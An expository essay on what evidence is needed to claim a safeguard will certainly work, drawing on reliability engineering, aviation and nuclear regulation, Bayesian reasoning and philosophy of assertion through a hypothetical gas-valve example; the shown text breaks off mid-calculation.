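# Claims that a safeguard will certainly work: what evidence they need and how to argue about them

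## What it means to say that a safeguard will certainly work

A safeguard is a device, procedure or institution meant to prevent a harm or to stop it once it has begun. Some safeguards are physical, such as pressure relief valves, airbags, stall warnings in aircraft, and a test computer that its operators keep off the internet. Others are arrangements among people, such as an inspectorate that licenses reactors, an evacuation drill, or a company rule that two managers must sign before a dangerous job starts. Process engineers group both kinds together. For example, Rausand's lecture slides, *Reliability of Safety Systems*, list fire walls, automatic shutdown systems and evacuation procedures as "layers of protection".

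People who own, sell or oversee a safeguard often say that it is certain to work. This can mean several things, ranging from modest claims that are easy to check to claims so strong that it is hard to see what could establish them. Reliability engineering, the study of how and how often things fail, has terms that distinguish these meanings.

### Four claims about one valve

In a hypothetical plant, a pipe feeds flammable gas into a pressure vessel. If the pressure exceeds a limit, a sensor detects it, a small computer sends a signal, and an emergency shutdown valve closes to cut off the gas. A *demand* is an occasion when the safeguard has to act, and a test simulates one. The valve has closed in all 1,000 of its tests, and its owner tells a visitor that it "cannot fail".

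The owner may mean only that the valve *has not failed*. This claim depends on an accurate test log and a sensible definition of failure. If the vessel can withstand only ten seconds of rising pressure and the valve took forty seconds to shut, the valve failed, even if the technician wrote "closed". With both in place, the claim is a fact about the past. It is evidence about how the valve will perform the next time it is needed, but not a guarantee.

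Or the owner may mean that the valve *fails less often than some stated rate*, say once in 1,000 demands. This claim is true if failures stay below that rate over a very long run of demands like those the plant will produce, so it could still be correct even if the valve stuck tomorrow.

*It will not fail* is a prediction that a safeguard will work on every one of a particular set of future demands, and it can come true by luck. Suppose that a valve fails with probability *p* on each demand, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A rather poor valve that fails on average once in 100 demands, and meets only five in its working life, has about a 95% chance of never failing. Suppose instead that there are 10,000 much better valves, each of which fails on average once in 10,000 demands and meets ten. An owner who predicts that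 one of these valves will not fail has about a 99.9% chance of being right, but a manufacturer who makes the same prediction about all of them should expect about ten failures.

*It cannot fail* is a far stronger claim. It requires that there be no way for the valve to fail: no seal that can wear out, no power supply that can fail, no mechanic who can leave the valve disconnected, and no mistake in the computer's program. A valve that can fail, but very rarely does, would most likely have produced the same perfect log.

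These claims cannot be ranked simply from strongest to weakest. A valve that cannot fail will not fail. But a valve that will not fail may still have a high failure rate, because it may rarely or never be needed, and a valve with a low failure rate may still fail.

Aircraft certification, for example, rarely accepts the claim that a part cannot fail. *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on how manufacturers can show that an aircraft's systems are safe. Under this guidance, designers must assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and make sure that the result is not catastrophic. The exceptions are narrow, such as a failure so physically implausible that the FAA agrees nobody should expect ever to see it.

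The FAA uses the term "extremely improbable" for catastrophic failures that take several things going wrong together, and defines it in both words and numbers. In words, it means that nobody expects the failure to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type, which amounts to "it will not happen". In numbers, it means an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less, which is a claim about a rate. If relevant experience indicates that the failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough to satisfy the rule.

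Strigini (2025), a software reliability researcher, told a workshop that stating a claim formally sometimes shows it to be outlandish, but that a similar, usually more modest claim might be provable, though only after someone has found evidence for it.

### Demands, hours and causes of failure

The natural measure for a safeguard that sits idle until something goes wrong is its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not do its job on an occasion when it is needed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. Equipment that works all the time, such as a computer actively controlling a dangerous process, has no separate demands to count, so engineers use a *failure rate per hour*. Measures for other jobs include the chance of completing a whole mission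 without failure and *availability*, the share of time for which a system is working.

Choosing a measure takes judgement, because a measure can leave out differences that matter. Littlewood and Strigini point out that two air traffic control systems may be out of action for the same total time each year, one through rare, long outages and the other through frequent, short ones. They say the frequent, short outages are probably more dangerous. Flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a failure rate per flight may be more useful to an airline than a rate per hour.

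A probability per demand also says little about accidents until one knows how often demands arrive. As a rough rule,

dangerous events per year ≈ demands per year × probability of failure on demand.

If the valve fails once in 1,000 demands and the pressure runs away once a year, an unprotected runaway will happen on average once in 1,000 years. With the same valve, if the pressure runs away every week, one will happen about every 19 years.

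"Failure" is also ambiguous. According to Rausand, a shutdown system must act when a demand occurs and must not act when there is none. A valve that closes without a demand has therefore failed, but usually harmlessly, and engineers call this a safe failure. When the owner said "cannot fail", he presumably meant only dangerous failures, though he did not say so.

The difference between random failures and design faults matters a good deal for evidence. Random failures happen when parts break through ageing or stress. A seal may perish in one valve six years before the same kind of seal perishes in an identical valve, and a new seal of that kind fixes the problem. A *design fault* is a mistake in the design or the software, so every copy has it. If the program in a shutdown computer misreads any pressure above 100 bar, every computer of that model will fail on the same demand, and replacing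 one with another won't help. Only a change to the design removes the fault. Rausand classes design faults as "systematic" failures, a wider class that also includes mistakes in manufacture, installation and operation.

A probability of failure on demand makes sense for software, even though a program with no faults never fails and a program that fails on some input will fail on that input every time. The probability reflects uncertainty about exactly which situations the plant will produce, and about which untried ones would trigger a fault that has not yet been found and fixed.

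### The function, the conditions and the period

Any claim that a safeguard works presupposes a function, conditions of use and a period, because no safeguard works at everything, everywhere and for ever. Rausand's definition of "safety integrity" includes all three. It is the probability that a system performs the required safety functions under all the stated conditions within a stated period of time. Similarly, the US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that anyone who calls software dependable should state the properties they claim, the assumptions about the environment on which the claim rests, and the level of dependability, preferably as a number.

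A claim about the valve that fills in these parts might be that it will shut off the gas completely within ten seconds of the signal, at full flow, with dry gas, between −10 and 40 degrees, for the next five years, provided that the staff change the seals every year. The owner's 1,000 tests may have met only some of these conditions. If the technicians turned the gas off for every test to avoid stopping production, none of the tests showed that the valve can close against full flow.

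A safeguard can also become unreliable when conditions change, even if the safeguard itself does not. The National Research Council notes that the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable in that rocket. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same computer operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. The FAA also makes "extremely improbable" conditional on manufacturers building the aircraft to the approved design and on others flying and maintaining it by the approved procedures.

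That last condition is about people. According to the National Research Council, if a system meets its target only when its operators behave in a certain way, the operators are part of the system, and the evidence should include the probability that they do behave that way. If the plant's valve closes only after an operator presses a button, for example, its 1,000 successes are successes of the valve and the operator together. The same terms apply to institutions. When a company proposes something dangerous, the proposal is a demand on its regulator, and if the regulator approves it, the safeguard has failed on that demand.

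A well-specified claim that a safeguard will work does not establish that the plant is safe. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A tank with a relief valve and thinner, less reliable walls can be safer.

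### How reliable, and how sure

Suppose an engineer says she is 95% confident that a valve fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. People often confuse these two numbers. The "one in 1,000" is a limit on how often the valve fails, and the "95%" is how confident her evidence entitles her to be that the valve meets that limit. A salesman who calls the valve "99.9% certain" might mean that it works 999 times in 1,000, or that he is 99.9% sure of some claim about it that he hasn't stated.

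A safeguard's probability of failure and people's confidence in that figure can change independently. An old type of valve with forty years of service records may fail once in 100 demands, and its users may be very sure of that figure. A new type may be a thousand times less likely to fail, but its buyers may be only 60% sure that it is. Another year of good test results would make them more confident without changing the valve itself. The same evidence can usually support either a lower failure figure with less confidence or a higher one with more.

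Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, in *Confidence*, describe an argument for dependability as reasoning from assumptions and evidence to a claim, at a particular level of confidence. In related work, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues separate the probability of failure on demand that an expert claims from the expert's confidence in that claim, which is also a probability. They add that one can rarely be certain that such a claim is true. Much of the doubt comes from gaps in knowledge of the system, so they expect expert judgement to remain part of these arguments.

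Regulators use the distinction too. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) gives one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure probability that anyone can justify with current techniques for a single computer-based safety system. Failure probabilities in the guide are conservative estimates unless it specifies otherwise, where "conservative" means a confidence of 95 to 99%. Analysts typically use best estimates instead in the model that adds up the risks of a whole nuclear plant, so the same shutdown system can correctly have two different failure figures.

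### Targets, assumed reliability and demonstrated reliability

Some real targets give a sense of scale, but they use different measures, so the rows can't be compared directly. The levels from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, apply to safeguards that are called on to act no more than about once a year.

| System | Target | What it amounts to | Source |
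|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, each catastrophic failure condition | on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or less | one in a billion hours, or some 114,000 years of continuous flight | FAA |
| A key computer system for US air traffic control (early 1990s) | out of action less than 10⁻⁷ of the time | 3 seconds a year | Littlewood and Strigini |
| Safety processor for urban trains | below 10⁻¹² per hour | one failure in about 114 million years | Littlewood and Strigini |
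| IEC 61508, highest level | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand | one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands | Rausand |
| IEC 61508, lowest level | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ per demand | one failure in 10 to 100 demands | Rausand |

None of these is zero, and even the highest level of the standard allows for a failure now and then.

The FAA traces the aviation figure to the 1960s, when the British aviation authority was setting standards for Concorde. The authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so it allowed those systems one severe accident per ten million hours in total. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

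One in a billion is the allowed probability for each kind of catastrophic failure, and the FAA warns that it is neither a goal nor an expectation for the accident rate. It applies only to causes that can be controlled statistically, and Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the requirement left out software faults. The limit is also less strict than it looks, because by their estimate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given kind.

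A target is a number that somebody requires. It becomes an *assumed reliability* when someone takes it for granted in a design, a model or a statement. Suppose the plant's risk analyst expects one pressure runaway a year, copies a failure probability of one in 10,000 from the valve's specification, and reports one accident in 10,000 years. If the valve is actually ten times more likely to fail than its specification says, the correct figure is one accident in 1,000 years. An owner who says "cannot fail" and means it literally is assuming a probability of failure on demand of zero. *Demonstrated reliability* is the reliability that tests, service records or sound analysis support, with a stated confidence.

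Safety regulators try to keep people from assuming much more than they have demonstrated. When a result depends on an assumption that nobody can validate, the FAA asks for extra caution in the analysis or the design, or for proof that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong. ONR's default is that the operator of a nuclear site should assume a computer-based safety system fails on about three demands in ten, unless there is a robust justification for a better figure.

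## Certainty, high probability and the right to assert

When the owner says that his valve is certain to close, he may mean that he feels no doubt, that his evidence rules out the valve sticking, or that the probability of its closing is exactly one. It is easy to confuse these meanings and so mistake a confident manner for proof.

Philosophers call the feeling of certainty *psychological certainty*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008), a belief has it when the believer is supremely convinced. This takes no evidence, so an owner can become certain that a safeguard will work just by reading its brochure. *Epistemic certainty* depends on the grounds for a belief. Klein (1998), in *Certainty*, counts a proposition as certain for someone only if she is fully warranted in believing it and has no legitimate grounds whatsoever to doubt it. Plenty of people feel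 certain without coming near this standard, and it is possible to meet it and still feel nervous.

The valve's owner does not meet this standard. Seals wear out, and his technicians may have turned the gas off for every test, either of which is a legitimate reason for doubt. The usual examples of epistemic certainty are claims such as "I exist" and simple truths of logic, not predictions about how machinery will behave.

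On one proposal, a belief is certain when the believer's evidence gives it a probability of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the problem that evidence can do this only if it has a probability of one itself. For the test log to make it certain that the valve will close, the log would have to be certain too, and so would the evidence that nobody miscopied it.

### Cromwell's rule

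A probability here measures how unsure somebody is. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, explains this measure with an urn of balls. Someone who gives a one in 1,000 chance that the valve has a particular fault is as unsure about the fault as they would be about drawing the only red ball from an urn of 1,000 balls. A probability of zero corresponds to an urn with no red balls.

Lindley advised against using probabilities of zero or one except for things that logic can settle. He called this Cromwell's rule. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* traces the name to Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

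The reason for the rule lies in Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose the question is whether the valve has a design fault that makes it stick at full flow, and the evidence is a warning, such as a report that the same model stuck at another plant. Then

P(fault, given the warning) = P(warning if fault) × P(fault) ÷ [P(warning if fault) × P(fault) + P(warning if no fault) × P(no fault)].

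Suppose a warning has a 90% chance of appearing if the fault exists and a 1% chance if it doesn't. An engineer who starts with a one in 1,000 probability that the fault exists gets 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%, after seeing the warning. The owner, who starts at zero, stays at zero because the numerator is multiplied by his starting probability. If more warnings arrive, and they are independent given whether the fault exists, the gap between the two people's estimates grows quickly.

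| Warnings received | Owner's probability of a fault | Engineer's probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.1% |
| one | 0 | 8.3% |
| two | 0 | 89% |
| three | 0 | 99.9% |

Because the owner started by giving the fault a probability of zero, he has to treat every warning as a false alarm, even though he takes each one into account. If he then sees something that could only happen if the fault were real, the formula gives him zero divided by zero, which is undefined. In practice, most people would change their minds at that point, which suggests that their "zero" was really a small number, but a zero typed into a risk model stays there until somebody removes it.

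Unlike a probability of zero, a very small probability can rise with evidence, but it may take a lot. Someone who starts at one in a trillion needs seven such warnings before a fault seems more likely than not, while the engineer needs two.

Evidence also cannot move an ordinary starting probability to exactly zero. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains this using odds on a logarithmic scale, where each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a finite amount and probabilities of zero and one lie infinitely far away. Even a million successful tests cannot reduce a safeguard's probability of failure to zero.

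Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, disagrees with part of this. He discusses *regularity*, a stricter principle that no coherent hypothesis should get a probability of zero. The philosopher David Lewis defended it for a person's starting probabilities, arguing that anyone who breaks it will refuse to believe some things whatever the evidence. Greco replies that no human being can follow it, because there are too many coherent hypotheses. A poker player doesn't allow for the chance that her opponent holds a countess of clovers, and leaving a possibility out of a model amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Adding an entry for "something else" doesn't help much, since it is hard to say how likely that is or what would follow from it. He thinks we should want people to be ready to throw out the model and build another.

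This seems right about risk models, which include the failures that somebody thought of but usually leave out the possibility of a mistake in the analysis itself. It doesn't excuse the owner, because everyone in the industry knows that a valve can stick. Unlike the countess of clovers, a stuck valve is a possibility he could have named, yet he assigned it zero probability.

### What a speaker needs before saying it flatly

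"The valve will close" is a plain assertion, with no probability attached. Philosophers disagree about what someone needs to make such an assertion properly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* surveys the main proposals.

Timothy Williamson's rule is to assert only what you know. One argument for it is that people often challenge a flat statement by asking "How do you know?", and the speaker can't reasonably reply that he never claimed to know. Another is that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, even though both halves could be true. Williamson compares asserting something without knowing it to giving an order without the authority to give it.

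Jennifer Lackey and Igor Douven require less. They hold, roughly, that a speaker may assert what it is reasonable for her to believe, so an honest person with good evidence does nothing wrong even if she is mistaken. Jason Stanley requires certainty, partly because "the valve will close, but I'm not certain that it will" sounds about as odd as the sentence about dogs.

The standard test case is a lottery. Ann holds one of 10,000 tickets, there is one prize, and before the draw she says "this ticket will lose". She is almost bound to be right, yet many people feel that she shouldn't say it. Williamson can explain this by saying that she doesn't know it will lose, and Stanley by saying that she isn't certain. Lackey and Douven have more difficulty, because her belief is very reasonable and they have to explain away the feeling that something is wrong. It is also awkward for them that if Ann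 may say this about her ticket, someone else may say it about each of the others, and one of those 10,000 statements is false.

If a speaker knows only that a valve fails on one demand in 10,000, her statement "the valve will close" is in the same position as "this ticket will lose", and anyone who objects to Ann's statement should object to hers. The valve statement sounds more natural, probably because listeners assume that she knows something particular about this valve, for instance that a mechanic took it apart yesterday and found nothing wrong. On Williamson's view, such an inspection might be enough for knowledge, but only if the valve does close. If it sticks, she didn't know and so broke the rule, though perhaps excusably. On Lackey's and Douven's view, she spoke properly either way, as long as her evidence was about real demands and not just tests with the gas off.

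Stanley's rule gives strange results here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes him to mean subjective certainty. If so, the rule allows the overconfident owner to say that the valve will close but forbids the careful engineer from saying it, which is the opposite of what safety requires. If the rule requires epistemic certainty instead, it never allows anyone to say it.

This dispute is not settled. Kvanvig, for example, rejects Williamson's rule in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*. For safeguards, the more serious problem may be how people use a flat statement once they have accepted it. The philosopher John Hawthorne imagines someone who holds a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery with a $5,000 prize. She reasons that the ticket is a loser, so she will get nothing if she keeps it and should sell it for a penny. Each step follows, but the ticket is worth 50 cents on average,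 so she loses an average of 49 cents by treating a small chance of winning as no chance.

The owner can make the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose his valve has to close once a year, fails one time in 10,000, and each failure would allow an explosion costing $1 billion. The average loss is $100,000 a year, so a backup that caught half of the valve's failures would be worth up to $50,000 a year. If he reasons from "the valve will close", he will conclude that the backup is worth nothing.

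### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that nobody can say how much evidence is enough without considering how serious a mistake would be.

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a scientific hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence for it is strong enough.
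4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner says we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He also wonders how probable the Manhattan Project's scientists required it to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever framed the question that way.

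A standard piece of decision theory turns premise 4 into a number. If correct decisions cost nothing, it pays to accept a hypothesis when its probability is higher than

harm of wrongly accepting ÷ (harm of wrongly accepting + harm of wrongly rejecting).

If shipping bad buckles costs $4,000 and scrapping good ones costs $1,000, the manufacturer should ship when the probability that the buckles are good is above 80%. If releasing a poisonous batch of the drug does harm equivalent to $100 million and destroying a good batch costs $10,000, the threshold is 99.99%.

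Critics have mostly disputed premise 1. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, but should report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This view has considerable merit. The same model of valve might protect a remote pumping station and a plant beside a school, and no single threshold suits both. An engineer who reports "it works" has chosen a threshold for every buyer without knowing what they stand to lose. Reporting "one failure in 10,000 demands" lets each buyer apply their own.

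Rudner anticipated this objection and answered that anyone who reports that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and so has made the same kind of judgement. This does not follow, because a person can be 99% confident of something without having accepted a second hypothesis about her own confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is faulty, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. That distinction does seem to matter. An engineer may not choose how confident she is, but she does choose what figure to put in a report, and that choice will affect other people.

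To reach that figure, she also had to decide whether a valve that shut in eleven seconds instead of ten had failed, whether to throw out the test on the day the power dipped, and whether to use a best estimate or a conservative figure. The case for the conservative figures that the ONR uses rests on the harm that underestimating the risk could cause.

Jeffrey is right that a probability is more useful than a verdict, but he is wrong if he thought that giving one frees the expert from judgements about harm. In practice, experts should report the probability together with the choices behind it. Rudner similarly thought that objectivity lay at least partly in being precise about which value judgements an inquiry involves.

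### Whether knowledge depends on the stakes

Some philosophers go further than Rudner and say that the seriousness of a mistake affects both how much evidence to ask for and whether a person *knows* something, a view called *pragmatic encroachment*. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argue for it from the seemingly harmless principle that if you know something, it is proper to act on it. This implies that if it would not be proper for you to act on something, you don't know it.

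Suppose a clerk and a welder have read the same test log for a valve. The clerk is deciding whether to order a replacement this month or next. The welder is about to climb into the pressure vessel, with only the closed valve between him and the gas. The clerk can reasonably act on the assumption that the valve will close when shut, but the welder would be reckless to do so without a further check. According to Fantl and McGrath's principle, the welder doesn't know that the valve will close, while the clerk may well know.

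Ordinary speech gives this some support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a healthy person who turns down very cheap health insurance. His family may well tell him that he doesn't *know* that he won't fall gravely ill. But it is odd that two people with the same evidence about the same valve should differ in what they know because one of them is the welder. Keith DeRose thinks the change is in the word "know", which people hold to a higher standard in some conversations than in others. One could also say that the welder does know and should check anyway, but then knowledge is not enough to act on, and Fantl and McGrath's principle must be given up.

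Nobody in this dispute thinks the welder should climb in. But if a manager says "we know it closes" in the office, where it is true, and then repeats it to the welder, he may take it as permission to climb in.

### Beyond reasonable doubt

Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the level of evidence at which a court is prepared to punish someone, knowing that it will sometimes punish the wrong person. A jury can find someone guilty by this standard without claiming that he cannot be innocent. The standard specifies "reasonable" doubt because there is always some story, however wild, in which he didn't do it.

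The formula for Rudner's threshold roughly illustrates how this works, though courts do not normally give jurors a number. A juror who thinks it ten times as bad to convict an innocent person as to acquit a guilty one should convict if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If she thinks it a hundred times as bad, the threshold is about 99%. Even at 99%, about one in every hundred people convicted on evidence of exactly that strength would be innocent.

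Descartes had a similar idea, which he called *moral certainty*. The French version of his *Principles*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as certainty that is sufficient to regulate our behaviour and that concerns things we never normally doubt, though we know they could, strictly speaking, be false.

An official who is satisfied "beyond reasonable doubt" about a safeguard has therefore decided to let the plant run, but she hasn't shown that the valve will close. It also matters what she is satisfied of, because a trial concerns one past event, while a valve faces repeated demands. If she is 99% sure that the valve fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, that may be good enough. But if she can say only that it has a 99% chance of closing each time, and demands come every week, she should expect a failure about every two years. The burden of proof, meaning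 whether the owner has to convince the official or the other way round, is a separate question.

### "The lift is safe"

This may seem fussy. People say "the lift is safe" every day without giving a probability, and no harm comes of it. A visitor who asks if the lift is safe wants to know whether to take it or the stairs. Telling her that fatal accidents do occur would mislead her, because people normally mention a risk only when they think it is worth acting on. And if everyone hedged every sentence, hedges would no longer work as warnings.

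This objection is right about everyday speech. The speaker has moral certainty, the visitor understands this, and she loses nothing when he leaves out the rest. Sometimes it is even right to say more than one's evidence supports. Kvanvig, in *Norms of Assertion*, notes that everyone in the debate accepts that a speaker may break the rules when a life is at stake. A rescuer who isn't sure of the rope can shout "it'll hold!" to a climber who will fall if she hesitates.

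The case is different when the lift's manufacturer says the same words to a hospital deciding whether to pay for a second brake. The visitor was asking about one ride, which almost any lift will get through, but the hospital is asking about a rare failure over millions of rides. Calling the lift "safe" treats the chance of that failure as zero. If the hospital believes the manufacturer, it won't buy the brake, and the patients who ride in the lift can't check what the manufacturer told the hospital.

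Several philosophers of assertion leave room for this. Sanford Goldberg holds that what a speaker needs in order to assert something depends partly on what the people in the conversation can reasonably take each other to want and need to know. Often the speaker needs knowledge, sometimes less, and sometimes perhaps certainty. John Turri treats guaranteeing as a separate speech act, stronger than asserting. Lackey describes a doctor whose only source for her patient's diagnosis of pancreatic cancer is a colleague at the lab. The doctor knows the diagnosis, but Lackey thinks she is in no position to announce it as his doctor, because she can't explain it or say what the tests showed. A safety manager who repeats the manufacturer's assurance without looking at the test log is in much the same position, even if the assurance is true.

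A guarantee can be honest without certainty, though, or nobody could honestly guarantee any safeguard. A watchmaker who guarantees her watches for two years accepts that some may stop. She promises to repair those that do, which makes up for her incomplete evidence that they will all keep working. The valve's owner can't offer a similar remedy to the people who work beside the pressure vessel. He can promise to compensate their families, but he can't undo an explosion, so his guarantee is worth only as much to the workers as the evidence behind it.

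## The chance that the argument for safety is wrong

The evidence that a failure is rare is usually an argument that concludes with a probability. The valve's owner, for example, might produce an engineer's report that calculates one failure in a million demands. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that such a figure is the probability of failure assuming the argument is sound. The engineer can't include the chance that her whole analysis is mistaken, and when her figure is very small, that chance may be much larger.

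### From one in a billion to one in a million

Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Either the catastrophe happens and the argument is sound, or it happens and the argument is flawed. These cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability of two things together is the probability of one of them times the probability of the other given the first. So

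P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. A risk report supplies only P(X|A).

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so they give it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. They also think the catastrophe unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and give that one in 1,000 too. Then

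P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to one that the argument had been flawed. Even if the report had called the catastrophe impossible, making the first term zero, the total would still be one in a million.

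Correcting for the chance that the argument is wrong matters mainly when the calculated risk is tiny and the harm is enormous. The correction would hardly change a calculated risk of 10%. An extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths is worth a second study, but the same chance of a house fire isn't.

Ord and colleagues used retractions of biomedical papers to estimate how often arguments are flawed. Journals had retracted about six papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is only a rough guide, since many flawed papers are never retracted and some retractions are for misconduct. A record of how often past safety claims proved wrong would be more useful.

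Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, makes the same distinction with an election forecast. In his example, a computer model gives the incumbent a greater than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and you have no other information. That figure is the confidence *inside* the argument. Your own confidence, *outside* it, should be a good deal lower, because programmers introduce bugs and website staff mix up candidates far more often than once in a billion times. Alexander adds that if you are only 99% sure an argument against some disaster is sound, it can reduce your probability of the disaster by a factor of 100 at most. However small a probability the argument gives, there is a 1% chance that it is unsound and your earlier estimate still applies.

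### Theory, model and calculation

Analysts commonly separate doubts about a model from doubts about the numbers they put into it. Ord and colleagues think this distinction is too crude because it leaves out mistakes in the calculations and flaws in the theory behind the model. They divide the ways an argument can fail into three types.

A *theory* error is a mistake in the background science. Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth, so Kelvin could not have found the mistake by checking his work more carefully.

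In a *model* error, the science is adequate but the analyst applies it badly, often by leaving something out. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers at Los Alamos predicted an explosion of four to eight megatons. They were experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high, but they had neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The yield was 15 megatons, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

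A *calculation* error is a mistake in carrying out the calculation. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

The theory and the model only have to be good enough for the job. Newton's mechanics is inadequate for electrons in atoms but perfectly adequate for a valve. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, then

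P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C),

assuming that slips in the working are no more likely when the theory or model is bad. Suppose an assessor reads the report on the valve. She is 99.5% sure of the theory of how seals and springs age. She is 97% sure that the model includes everything important, since it assumes dry gas and the plant's gas is sometimes wet. She is 98.5% sure of the arithmetic. Multiplying these gives about 95%, which is lower than any of the three.

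Longer arguments are also more likely to contain a flaw, because each step could be wrong. In 1999 a group of physicists estimated that the risk of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator near New York, destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year of operation. Their analysis took around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, over a million times the risk that the physicists had calculated.

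### A worst case for the valve

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply this reasoning to newly approved systems such as aircraft. They use three numbers:

- *qL* is the claimed upper limit on the probability of failure on demand.
- *pL* is the assessor's confidence that the claim is true.
- *qH* is the highest failure probability she thinks possible if the claim is false.

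The expected probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

pL·qL + (1 − pL)·qH.

For the valve, the claim is one failure in a million demands and the assessor is 95% confident in the argument for it. If the argument is wrong, she is sure that the valve is no worse than a poor valve of its type, which fails once in 100 demands. The bound is

0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 10⁻² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴,

or one failure in 2,000 demands, 500 times the claimed figure. The table shows what happens when one number changes at a time.

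| Claimed limit (qL) | Confidence (pL) | Limit if the claim is false (qH) | Bound on expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 95% | 10⁻² | 5.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 95% | 10⁻² | 5.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0 ("cannot fail") | 95% | 10⁻² | 5.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 10⁻² | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 95% | 10⁻³ | 0.51 × 10⁻⁴ |

Making the claim a thousand times stronger, or even claiming that the valve cannot fail at all, lowers the bound by only about 0.2%, because the claimed figure affects only the first term, which was already negligible. An owner who wants a lower bound should spend money on checking the argument, or on showing that the valve would still be fairly good if the argument failed. Bishop and colleagues find that a lower claimed figure does help in the long run, as failure-free service makes the bad case less believable.

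The bound averages two very different possibilities, so it can mislead when the valve faces many demands. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the valve's true failure probability is 10⁻⁶, as claimed, and a 5% chance that it is 10⁻². Over 1,000 demands, the bound gives an average of half a failure. That average combines a 95% chance of a valve that will almost certainly work every time with a 5% chance of one that will fail about ten times.

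If the assessor can't set a limit on how bad the valve might be, qH is one and the bound becomes very high. In Bishop and colleagues' example, a new type of aircraft has a claimed accident probability of one in a million per flight, with 90% confidence in the argument. If the assessor can't rule out that the aircraft is certain to crash when the argument is wrong, the bound for its first flight is about one in ten. The bound is so high because the example uses no information about what happens if the main argument fails, and it doesn't mean that one new aircraft type in ten crashes on its first flight.

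Their remedy is to add backup arguments, which make more modest claims with more confidence. For the valve, suppose a separate argument from the records of similar valves makes the assessor 90% sure that, even if the main claim is false, the valve fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The bound falls to

0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × (0.9 × 10⁻³ + 0.1 × 10⁻²) ≈ 10⁻⁴,

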